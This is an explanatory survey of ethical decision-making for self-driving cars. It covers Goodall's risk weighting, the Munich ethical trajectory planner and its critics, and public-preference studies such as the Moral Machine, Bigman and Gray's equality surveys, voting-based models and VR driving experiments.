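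Goodall also pointed out that people rarely notice the ethical decisions they make at the wheel. A driver who swerves around a jaywalker accepts a small danger to protect someone else. Self-driving software has to set in advance how much room to leave a pedestrian, how closely to follow the car in front and where to drive in the lane. These choices shift risk from one person to another, and over enough miles the shifted risk leads to crashes.

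His main example came from a Google patent. A self-driving car has stopped behind a large truck at a junction, and the truck hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give the car a better view but might cause a collision. The patent lists what could go wrong and multiplies each severity by its probability:

| What could go wrong | Severity | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
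| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| The car loses information from its camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

If the car has no right turn planned, the move carries a penalty of 8 points, so it makes sense only if the better view is worth more. A planned right turn raises the penalty to 58. The four kinds of collision add up to only 6.5 points, so disrupting the turn, at 50 points, counts nearly eight times as much. The patent's figures are only examples, but they show why Goodall liked the method. Anyone who thinks the turn matters too much can point to the number and ask for a change, and investigators can retrace the calculation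 after a crash.

The method also always recommends an action. Gerdes and Thornton's design prioritises avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. Goodall thought a car with such a ranking might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle instead of braking and having a minor collision.

He also saw that minimising total risk can be unfair. Another Google patent describes a car in the middle lane of a motorway, between a truck and a small car. Moving closer to the small car reduces the total risk, because a collision with it would do less damage. But over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without any of them having been asked. Similarly, if self-driving cars keep a longer distance behind vehicles that do a lot of damage in a crash, which tend to be heavy, more of the remaining crashes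 would involve small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer.

Goodall was also wary of putting a price on life. American transport officials at the time valued preventing a death at $9.4 million, but that figure is for small risks spread over many people, and nobody thinks it allows a person to pay that sum and kill someone. He suggested that the weight given to a risk should rise faster than its probability, so that a near-certain death counts for much more than the same expected harm spread over many people.

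### The Munich planner

Goodall described a method but did not build a planner. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, presented one that they had developed at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2023. In 2021 Geisslinger and others had already argued for an "ethics of risk" and proposed a cost function that combined total risk, priority for the worst-off and equal treatment. The newer planner adds responsibility and a limit on acceptable risk. It runs the usual planning cycle ten times a second, on paths that cover the next two seconds, and handles risk as follows:

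1. A neural network gives every other road user a most likely future position and a spread of less likely ones around it.
2. For each path, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm to get each person's risk.
3. Before scoring the paths, it sets aside any that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does.

The harm estimate starts with how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. If A and B collide, the planner works out the speed u at which they approach each other, then shares it out so that the lighter party suffers the larger change:

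$$u = \sqrt{(v_A-v_B\cos\alpha)^2+(v_B\sin\alpha)^2}, \qquad \Delta v_A = \frac{u\,m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

Here Δv_A is A's change in velocity, m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,400-kilogram car and a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle collide at a relative speed of 10 metres per second. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 9.3 metres per second and the car's by about 0.7.

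A second formula turns this change into a harm value between 0 and 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k}} \quad\text{with}\quad k = c_{\text{area}}+c_1\,\Delta v-c_0$$

H is the estimated probability of a serious or worse injury, meaning level 3 or above on a standard medical scale. The constants come from American crash records, with one set for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area accounts for which part of a vehicle is hit. In the records, crashes on the driver's side looked worse than crashes on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is always occupied. Geisslinger and colleagues made the two sides equal so that the formula would not bias the car towards hitting passengers.

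They leave out age, sex and other personal characteristics. They also decline to say whether death is worse than a disabling injury. As a result, a serious injury that heals counts the same as a death, which is itself a moral judgement.

Each person's risk changes along a path. The planner uses the highest value, because adding the risks from successive moments of the same encounter would count one possible collision many times.

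### A limit on acceptable risk

The maximum acceptable risk rules out manoeuvres that exceed it, even when they would save a lot of time. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that had Leben among its examiners, gives the example of a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming trucks. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because the planner's penalty for driving so far below the target speed outweighs its penalty for the risk. With a limit of one in ten million, the car stays behind the scooter, without needing a specific rule about scooters or safe distances.

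The planner has to look far enough ahead for this to work. If it looked one second ahead instead of two, the car could begin to overtake before the danger appeared in the calculation. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and compares the paths by risk alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave society to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility, and so where to set the limit. They suggest the safety of human drivers as a first indication. Speed limits already settle part of this question without specifying an acceptable level of risk.

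### How the planner compares risks

Below the limit, the planner still has to compare a path that endangers one person with a path that endangers another. The part of its cost function that deals with risk is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_BJ_B + w_EJ_E + w_MJ_M - w_BJ_R$$

The weights w set how much each term counts. The preprint prints J_B again in the last place, but the text makes clear that this is a misprint for J_R. The terms are:

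- **Total risk,** J_B, is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of people.
- **Inequality,** J_E, is the average difference in risk between two people, taken over all pairs.
- **Worst case,** J_M, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- **Responsibility,** J_R, reduces the weight of risks to people who helped to cause the danger.

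The worst-case term is the planner's version of maximin. Unlike Leben's rule, which compares chances of survival, it ignores the chance of a collision, so a one-in-a-million crash counts as much as a certain one. The power γ compensates for this. Harm values lie below 1, so raising them to that power makes them smaller and brings them closer in size to the other terms.

To assign responsibility, the planner works out the area that each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding it and receives a value r between 0 and 1. Motor vehicles always receive a small r because their weight makes them dangerous. Combining the first and last terms gives

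$$w_B\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-r_i)R_i$$

where R_i is person i's risk. With r = 0.5, someone's risk counts for half as much in this part of the score. Because r must stay below 1, nobody's risk drops out completely.

The formula above includes a correction from the dissertation. In the preprint, J_B is an average but J_R is a plain sum. With two people and r = 0.6, the responsible person's risk would have a net weight of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 in these two terms, so the car could improve its score by endangering that person. Geisslinger recognised this danger and divided J_R by the number of people too.

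Whether the formula should include responsibility is also debatable. Supporters of including it argue that it discourages people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. Geisslinger accepts that others may see it as punishment. A pedestrian fleeing an attacker can break the same rule as one who is not paying attention, and the car cannot tell them apart.

### An overtaking example

An invented case shows how the terms interact. A car with one occupant is overtaking a cyclist on a road with a barrier on the far side. The car can pass close to the cyclist or move towards the barrier. The risks are set much higher than in normal driving to make the arithmetic easier to follow, and γ is 1.

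| | Pass close to the cyclist | Move towards the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant's risk | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Total-risk term | 0.0105 | 0.007 |
| Inequality term | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Worst-case term | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.5295 | 0.509 |

A car that protected only its occupant would pass close to the cyclist, because that is eight times safer for the occupant. The Munich planner moves towards the barrier, because that option has a lower total risk and a smaller difference between the two people's risks. With a maximum acceptable risk of 0.01, it would have ruled out the close pass before calculating these scores. With a limit as strict as the one in the scooter example, the car would wait behind the cyclist.

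The worst-case term doesn't affect the choice here because it is equal on both paths, but it is far larger than the other terms. If the worst possible harm near the barrier were 0.53 instead of 0.5, the barrier path would score 0.539 and the car would pass close to the cyclist. A slightly worse injury in an unlikely crash would outweigh more than tripling the cyclist's risk. If γ were then 6 instead of 1, the worst-case terms would shrink to about 0.016 and 0.022 and the car would move towards the barrier again, so the choice of γ can decide who bears the risk.

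Responsibility can also change the comparison. If the cyclist had broken a traffic rule and been given an r of 0.5, the adjusted total-risk term would be 0.0055 on both paths. With a higher r, that term would favour the close pass, although the inequality term would still favour the barrier.

The inequality term can also make the planner choose a path that raises one person's risk and helps nobody. Suppose the car could pass just as close to the cyclist on a path that raised its occupant's risk from 0.001 to 0.010, with no benefit to anyone. The total-risk term would rise from 0.0105 to 0.015, but the inequality term would fall from 0.019 to 0.010, so with equal weights the planner would choose this path. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, because making one person worse off can reduce inequality without benefiting anyone. With two people, the problem disappears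 if the inequality term has less than half the weight of the total-risk term. Goodall's idea of making the penalty rise faster than the risk also avoids it, because that favours spreading risk but still penalises any increase in a person's risk.

The same formula applies to an unavoidable-harm dilemma. In the earlier three-option case, the car could brake and hit two pedestrians, swerve into a cyclist or drive into a wall. If we treat the chances of death as harm values and the collisions as certain, equal weights give scores of 0.65 for braking, 0.79 for the cyclist and 0.88 for the wall, so the car brakes. With γ at 6, the scores become 0.351, 0.346 and 0.391, so the car swerves into the cyclist.

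### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public library of traffic situations. Some are recordings of real traffic and others were invented to be dangerous. They compared three planners: their own, with equal weights; a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk; and a standard one that ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users and found that the standard planner was worst for every group. Their planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one but greatly reduced the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists.

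Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the comparison with weights from an online survey of 247 people, mostly German and mostly men. Their answers implied average weights of about 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for inequality and 0.35 for the worst case. The dissertation also tests each principle alone. The figures below are totals of the estimated harm from all simulated crashes, and "outside the car" includes vulnerable road users.

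| Planner | In the car | Outside the car | Vulnerable road users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst case only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The combined planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the selfish planner, from 3.41 to 1.50. Harm to people in the car rose by 0.51, and harm to people in other vehicles rose by about twice as much, from 3.16 to 4.23. Geisslinger describes the change as shifting harm from vulnerable road users to the car, which leaves out the increase for people in other vehicles.

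The planner that minimised only total risk did almost as well for vulnerable road users and slightly better for everyone else. Pedestrians and cyclists are easily hurt, so counting everyone's harm equally already strongly favours keeping away from them. In these simulations, most of the protection came from counting people outside the car at all, and the extra principles added little. The inequality planner was best for vulnerable road users, but compared with the total-risk planner, it increased harm in the car by 58% and reduced harm outside it by only about 1%. The worst-case planner did almost as badly as the one that ignored risk.

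Adding a limit on acceptable risk helped more than changing the mix of principles. With a limit of one in 100,000, the combined planner's total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. A limit ten times stricter raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the other vehicles following fixed tracks without reacting, so a car that slowed or stopped could be hit from behind.

The fixed traffic also made responsibility impossible to test, because the simulated drivers could do nothing to avoid a crash. There were few crashes, so small differences in the table may mean little. The simulation measured harm with the same kind of formula that the planner is built to minimise, so the test can show that the planner works as designed, but not how many real injuries it would prevent. The risk model accounts only for uncertainty about where others will move, not for the chance that the car has failed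 to detect them.

TUM (2023) announced that it would test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR. The road tests were still only planned when Geisslinger submitted the dissertation in October 2023. The prototype ran on a laptop, and the risk and responsibility calculations more than doubled the computing time for each path. Geisslinger thought that faster code and parallel processing could make it practical in a real car.

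### Can one formula combine several moral principles?

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) responded to the planner in the journal that had published it. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), the objection is that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that some of them can directly oppose each other.

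The worst-case term illustrates the problem of context. Rawls wanted principles for the basic institutions of a society, but the planner uses his idea to rank paths lasting two seconds. The term also leaves out the probability of a crash, which turns a rule about people's prospects into a rule about the worst thing that could happen. The inequality and total-risk terms conflict whenever the path with the lowest total risk is much safer for some people than for others.

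Geisslinger's dissertation treats such conflicts as the reason for combining principles, and gives an example of how each one goes wrong alone:

- Minimising total risk would give one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm, in preference to giving two people a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6 each.
- Equality would injure two people as badly as possible, for certain, in preference to giving just one of them a 10% chance of a slight injury.
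- The worst-case rule would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of the greatest harm for each person, although the total risk is higher.

These examples are good reasons not to rely on equality or the worst case alone. They do not show how much weight each principle deserves, and using a weighted sum to settle a conflict is only as justified as the weights themselves. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted the weights to come from a social consensus. Geisslinger admits that the survey averages are instead a compromise, because many participants would have chosen quite different weights. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that Paulo and Kirchmair argue in a later book that the public has to decide whom to save in such dilemmas.

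### Whose view of the risk?

Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the Munich planner estimates risk from the car's own information, while other road users have different information. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The car has tracked the other vehicle throughout, and its estimate that the manoeuvre is safe may be correct, but the other driver has not seen the car coming and cannot predict what it will do.

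Critics say the Munich planner ignores two differences between road users: how badly each would be hurt, and how uncertain each is about the other's movements. They are right about uncertainty, but their criticism is too broad because the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist and a car different harm values for the same collision.

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner with three settings. The egoistic setting minimises risk from the car's viewpoint, the altruistic setting minimises it from the viewpoints of the other road users, and the collective setting minimises the average of both. To take another driver's viewpoint, the car assumes that the driver has a rough but uncertain idea of the path the car has planned. The more uncertain the driver, the higher the risk the car assigns to the manoeuvre.

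The tests covered 683 scenarios: 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 recordings from an American motorway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk score by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the score for each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. These are percentages of different amounts, so we cannot subtract one from the other. The combined risk was no higher than under the egoistic setting in any comparison, and the improvement was largest when other drivers could predict the car well.

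The altruistic setting, which ignores the risk to the car's own passengers, had the worst combined risk. It put the car in much more danger without making others consistently safer than the collective setting did.

The collective car also drove differently depending on how well others could predict what it would do. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers were fairly sure of its next move, but slowed down and took a larger gap behind them when they were less sure. This can conflict with the Munich idea of responsibility. A cyclist who rides through a red light without looking may have little idea what the car will do, which would make the collective car more cautious, but the Munich planner would give that cyclist's risk less weight.

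As in the Munich study, the other vehicles did not react, and the results are risk scores, not injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at low, medium or high, because models that estimate what a driver knows about a self-driving car are still at an early stage. They compared the collective setting only with an egoistic one, so the figures do not show whether the collective setting would do better than the Munich planner.

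### Later planners

Other designs already use the Munich formulas. The agent that Li and Okhrin trained by trial and error uses the same harm formula and the terms for total risk, inequality and the worst case, but leaves out the term for responsibility. It practised in a simulator on traffic that Waymo, an American self-driving car company, had recorded in six cities. Dangerous moments were so rare in the recordings that the agent had to replay them more often to learn from them. The test was easier than real driving because the software predicted the movements of pedestrians and cyclists from the paths they had actually taken, with some random error added. A car on the road would not have that information.

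Other work questions whether probability times harm is the right measure. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares paths by how far they might break rules such as keeping in lane. Engineers can judge each possible violation by its average size, its worst case or the size it will exceed only rarely, and set a limit below which they accept it. In one example, they can justify a path by accepting a collision probability of up to 0.001, but the ranking of paths can change if they use the worst case instead. No path was best under every measure and limit.

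Risk is also only part of what people care about on the road. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) considers the reasons of drivers, cyclists, pedestrians, policymakers and society, who may disagree about how much safety, legality, efficiency and social norms matter. A car waiting behind a cyclist may share risk fairly and still annoy the drivers behind it, and a formula that measures only risk cannot be used to decide how much their delay should count.

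## Following what the public would choose

Every risk planner needs weights, and Geisslinger's dissertation took them from a survey of 247 people. Other researchers would give the public a larger role and have cars make the choices that most people would make. They argue that self-driving cars endanger everyone who uses the roads, including people who would never ride in one, and that neither engineers nor philosophers have any special authority to decide how to distribute that danger. They also argue that people who find the cars' choices repugnant may refuse to buy them or allow them on the roads, and everyone would then lose whatever safety the cars could offer.

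### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, relied mainly on the practical argument. They wrote that even if ethicists agreed on a solution, their work would be "useless" if citizens rejected it and kept driving their old cars. To find out what citizens wanted, they launched a website in June 2016 where each visitor saw 13 cartoon dilemmas and clicked on the outcome they preferred in each. In one, a car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, the man, woman and boy inside it will die.

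The website drew on about 26 million possible dilemmas. Each series had 13. Two dilemmas focused on each of six differences between the groups: species (humans or pets), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The remaining one was completely random. The dilemmas also varied in which group the car would hit if it did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

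Because the software mixed these features at random, the researchers could separate their effects. For age, they compared how often each group survived, averaged over all the other features:

$$\Delta_{\text{age}} = P(\text{survives} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{survives} \mid \text{old})$$

The value was 0.49, where zero would mean that age made no difference. When a young group faces an old one, exactly one of them survives, so the young survived in about 74.5% of these dilemmas and the old in about 25.5%.

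By the time of the paper, the website had collected 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the nine effects:

| Preference | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
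| High social status over low | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

These figures don't show how preferences vary from person to person. An effect of 0.35 for status could mean that everyone slightly favoured the executive over the homeless person. It could also mean that 35% of people always saved the executive and the rest saved each equally often.

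About 493,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these reversed a preference, and each changed the effects by less than 0.1. Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those whose answers were most alike, which produced three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
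- **Eastern:** many countries in East Asia and the Islamic world, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

The clusters differed mainly in the strength of each preference. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also showed a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets. Hölzer notes that no African cluster appeared because few people in Africa took part. He asks whether manufacturers would need different software for each country.

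Some of the national differences make that idea unattractive. People in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly, so cars that followed local preferences would protect the poor least where inequality was greatest. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, presumably because they were used to people breaking the rules.

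Awad and colleagues described the preferences for humans, for more lives and for the young as possible "building blocks" for public discussion, and thought the preferences for pedestrians and for staying on course too weak to matter much. They said that governments need not follow public opinion, and did not say that a German ethics commission was wrong to propose, in 2017, forbidding any distinction by age. But they warned that a government that gave children no priority would have to explain why, and would face a backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child.

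The researchers also accepted that their data could not settle the question. Visitors chose to take part, so they did not represent their countries, and the cartoons presented every victim's identity and fate as certain. The researchers also did not expect all nine preferences to become policy. Hölzer reports that Jean-François Bonnefon, a psychologist on the team, later explained that they had included social status to show the limits of using such experiments to guide policy.

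### Adding an equality option

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose one group or the other every time, so they could not say that sex or status should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this forced choice had created some of the preferences that appeared in the results.

They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, using samples chosen to resemble the two populations. Half the participants had to choose, for example, between cars that kill men to save women and cars that kill women to save men, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The other half were also offered an equality option, such as a car that treats the lives of men and women equally, and most chose it. According to Hölzer, the share who favoured people of high status was 79.7% without an equality option and 12.7%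 with one.

The wording of this option could be criticized for not mentioning killing, so in a second survey, of 843 Americans, the equality option said that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal characteristics.

| Favoured group | Saved this group when forced to choose | Chose equality, first wording | Chose equality, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
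| Women over men | 87.7% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Young over old | 96.1% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More lives over fewer | 99.6% | 39.7% | 17.9% (disputed) |

With the second wording, 84.7% also wanted cars to ignore status and 88.8% wanted them to ignore fitness. But 53.1% would spare people obeying the law over people breaking it.

Bigman and Gray then asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One would base its choices only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car had to swerve. The other would also use people's age, sex and status. The first car got 89.9% of the votes.

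Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars. They think the same reasoning applies to sex, age and class.

### The reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues on the Moral Machine team responded in the same issue of *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They agreed that how researchers ask about preferences affects the answers, but said this was also true of the equality option. Researchers could just as accurately describe it as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", they argued, and fewer participants might then choose it. They pointed out that the second wording had already reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

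They also argued that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have chosen on other grounds, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. That is true, but it shows only that not everyone ignored age. If half the visitors had ignored it and the other half had nearly always saved the young, the effect would still have been close to the 0.49 the team found.

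Their best evidence came from unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each preference, and move a slider to the middle to show that a feature should not count. Among 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position was off-centre for species, number, age and lawfulness. It was in the middle for sex, fitness, swerving, and pedestrians against passengers, which had all been weak preferences in the dilemmas. The only clear conflict between the dilemmas and the sliders was over status. People favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but used the sliders to say that status should not matter.

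The sliders are a weaker test than they seem, because each one started at a position the software had estimated from the visitor's earlier choices. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict the answers they had just given. Anyone who left the age slider alone would have counted as still favouring the young. The team partly addressed this by separately analysing people who had moved each slider, and found much the same pattern, but a starting point can influence even people who move away from it.

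Both sides therefore found that people reject discrimination by sex and status when they can say so directly. The two sides still disagree about age. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore it, while most people who used the sliders did not.

### How many would still save the larger group?

The public's answer on whether to save more people matters more for policy, since a car might one day be able to count people but is unlikely to know whether they are executives. In their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair treat the preference for saving the larger group as perhaps their most important finding. They report that in Bigman and Gray's second survey, 81.6% of participants still chose to save more lives and 17.9% chose equality.

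Hölzer thinks the book reverses these figures. He reads the supplementary tables as showing that 81.6% chose equality and only 17.9% would save more lives. If he is right, the book loses one of its main pieces of evidence.

The other evidence favours the book. Paulo and Kirchmair's chapter with Leonie Möck uses the same supplement's figures for the first survey, which are 60.0% for saving more lives and 39.7% for equality. The Moral Machine team, who also cite the supplement, wrote that this was the only question on which equality was not the most common answer. A fall from 39.7% to 17.9% is 21.8 points, which is within the range of falls they reported for the second survey. On Hölzer's reading, support for equality would have more than doubled, and it would be strange for Bigman and Gray to call lawfulness the only substantial departure from their first survey.

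The chapter supports Hölzer when it says that lawfulness was the only exception to the general preference for equality. This contradicts the chapter's own figures, probably because of a slip. About three in five people probably chose the larger group under the first wording, and about four in five under the second.

### What does it mean to treat people equally?

A car that must hit either a man or a woman could treat them equally by tossing a coin, staying on course or alternating between men and women from one crash to the next. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, which only rules out certain reasons for a decision. The car still needs a second rule to determine what it does.

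Coin-tossing is an unattractive second rule when the groups differ in size, because the car would kill the larger group half the time. In Bigman and Gray's first survey, only 0.3% of participants preferred to save fewer people. Always staying on course can also kill more people than necessary. Suppose a car will kill a mother and child unless it swerves left, killing only the child, or right, killing only the mother. A better rule would limit the car to the two options that kill only one person and have it choose between them at random.

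To find out which second rule people prefer, the researchers gave 102 participants three dilemmas: a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, and a child or an elderly person. Each dilemma appeared three times, with a different impartial rule as the third option.

| | Chose the impartial option |
|---|---|
| **By rule** | |
| Stay on course | 76.1% |
| Choose at random | 67.0% |
| Alternate | 61.1% |
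| **By dilemma** | |
| Man or woman | 89.5% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 73.5% |
| Child or elderly person | 41.2% |

Most participants were impartial about sex and status, but 59% wanted to save the child rather than the elderly person. In Bigman and Gray's surveys, only 22.2% and 38.8% had wanted to save the young. Paulo and colleagues think the difference may come from the wording. Bigman and Gray asked directly whether cars should treat people equally, without defining equal treatment, whereas participants in the new survey could choose impartiality only by choosing a specific rule, such as staying on course. The sample was small, but the result shows how easily public opinion on age changes with the question, so a government that wanted to follow the majority could find a survey to support either policy.

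Staying on course was the most popular of these three rules, even though it was the weakest of the Moral Machine's nine preferences. People may mainly prefer staying on course when they have no other reason to decide.

### Turning votes into software

Surveys give percentages, but a car needs an instruction for a situation that nobody has voted on. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, some of them from the Moral Machine team, showed how software could fill this gap. Their system has four steps:

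1. It collects people's choices between pairs of outcomes. They used about 18 million Moral Machine decisions by 1.3 million voters.
2. It builds a model of each voter, with a weight for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of children who survive or whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.
3. It averages the weights to produce one model that stands for all the voters.
4. When a car meets a dilemma, it uses the average model to score the available outcomes and chooses the highest score.

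If x is a list of an outcome's features and β_i is the list of voter i's weights, the model says that voter i values the outcome at

$$U_i(x) = \beta_i \cdot x + \text{noise}$$

The noise allows for the fact that people do not always choose consistently. With N voters, the car picks the outcome with the highest value of

$$\bar\beta \cdot x, \qquad \bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

The first three steps happen long before any crash, so the car does not have to run a million models in the last half-second. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, a wide range of reasonable voting rules would produce the same outcome.

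Averaging voters' preferences can, however, give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose a car must hit either one child or two elderly people. Two of three voters slightly favour saving the elderly people, and each gives that outcome a lead of 0.3. The third strongly favours saving the child and gives that outcome a lead of 1.0. The average is (0.3 + 0.3 − 1.0) ÷ 3, or about −0.13, so the car saves the child although two of the three voters would save the elderly people. In this model, a large weight means that a voter chose very consistently, so someone who always follows one simple rule has more influence than someone who finds the cases difficult.

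The individual models are also rough, because each has more than 20 weights but each voter made only about 14 choices on average. Many of the errors should cancel out over a million voters, but those caused by the survey's design will not. The system learned from forced choices, so it cannot distinguish a voter who thinks men's lives matter less from one who wanted an option to treat everyone equally. Engineers could delete the weights for sex and status, but they would then be overriding the data with their own moral judgment.

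### What people do at the wheel

Clicking on a cartoon is very different from driving. Researchers at the University of Osnabrück put people in virtual-reality headsets and had them steer a car towards one of two obstacles. In the first study, *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Leon Sütfeld and colleagues used people, animals and inanimate objects. They found that a simple model described the choices well. It gives each obstacle a single number for how much drivers value it, and the chance of hitting A instead of B depends only on the difference:

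$$P(\text{hit } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_B - v_A)}}$$

If drivers value obstacles A and B equally, they have a 50% chance of hitting A. If B's value is 2 points higher, the chance rises to about 88%. The researchers concluded that engineers could program human-like moral decisions into a machine. Peter König, one of the team, added that society still had to decide whether machines should follow moral values at all and, if so, whether they should act as people do.

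The drivers were less consistent when they had very little time to decide. Sütfeld and colleagues saw this as an argument for letting software choose, but it also raises the question of which choices the software should copy, because the same driver may have one set of values with a few seconds to think and a less orderly set in an emergency.

In a second Osnabrück study, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) tested 189 participants. When the choice was between one adult and two, or one and six, only seven participants hit the larger group. When it was between one and four, twelve did.

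Participants also tended to spare the younger person. To test whether participants spared children only because they looked smaller, the researchers added kneeling adults. Participants hit a standing adult more often than a kneeling one, but they still spared a standing child over a kneeling adult, so height alone could not explain the preference for children.

The pavement made less difference than the team had expected. Most participants drove onto it and hit one pedestrian to save a larger group in the road, although the tendency was clearer when the group had three or more people than when it had two. This conflicts with Evans and colleagues' rule that a car should never drive onto the pavement.

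In another set of trials, participants could save a group only by driving off a cliff. About half of them did so consistently, even to save one person. In the model that best fitted the participants as a whole, the switch to self-sacrifice came between four and five people saved. But the participants were in no real danger, and surveys suggest that people are less willing to choose self-sacrifice when buying a car. Some participants said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone. One had deliberately driven into the group to stop the car before the cliff, expecting only to injure people.

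Faulhaber and colleagues suggest that results like these could guide the programming of real cars. But a single scale of value based on them would reproduce the drivers' preference for saving the young along with their preference for saving more people. It would also reproduce whatever the drivers misunderstood about the danger.

### Learning from human feedback

The most recent attempt uses the method that AI companies use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the main system then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a program that would take over from a self-driving car's normal software when braking could not prevent a collision. The program would then choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve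 right.

The team wrote 200 collision scenarios, used 160 for training and kept 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, how many passengers it has and how many pedestrians are on each path. Two students with no training in ethics compared pairs of manoeuvres and said which was more ethical. If the reward model gives manoeuvres A and B the scores R_A and R_B, it predicts that people will prefer A with probability

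$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

This is the Osnabrück formula in another setting, with scores for actions instead of values for obstacles. The program's training reward was based 70% on the students' judgments and 30% on fixed safety rules.

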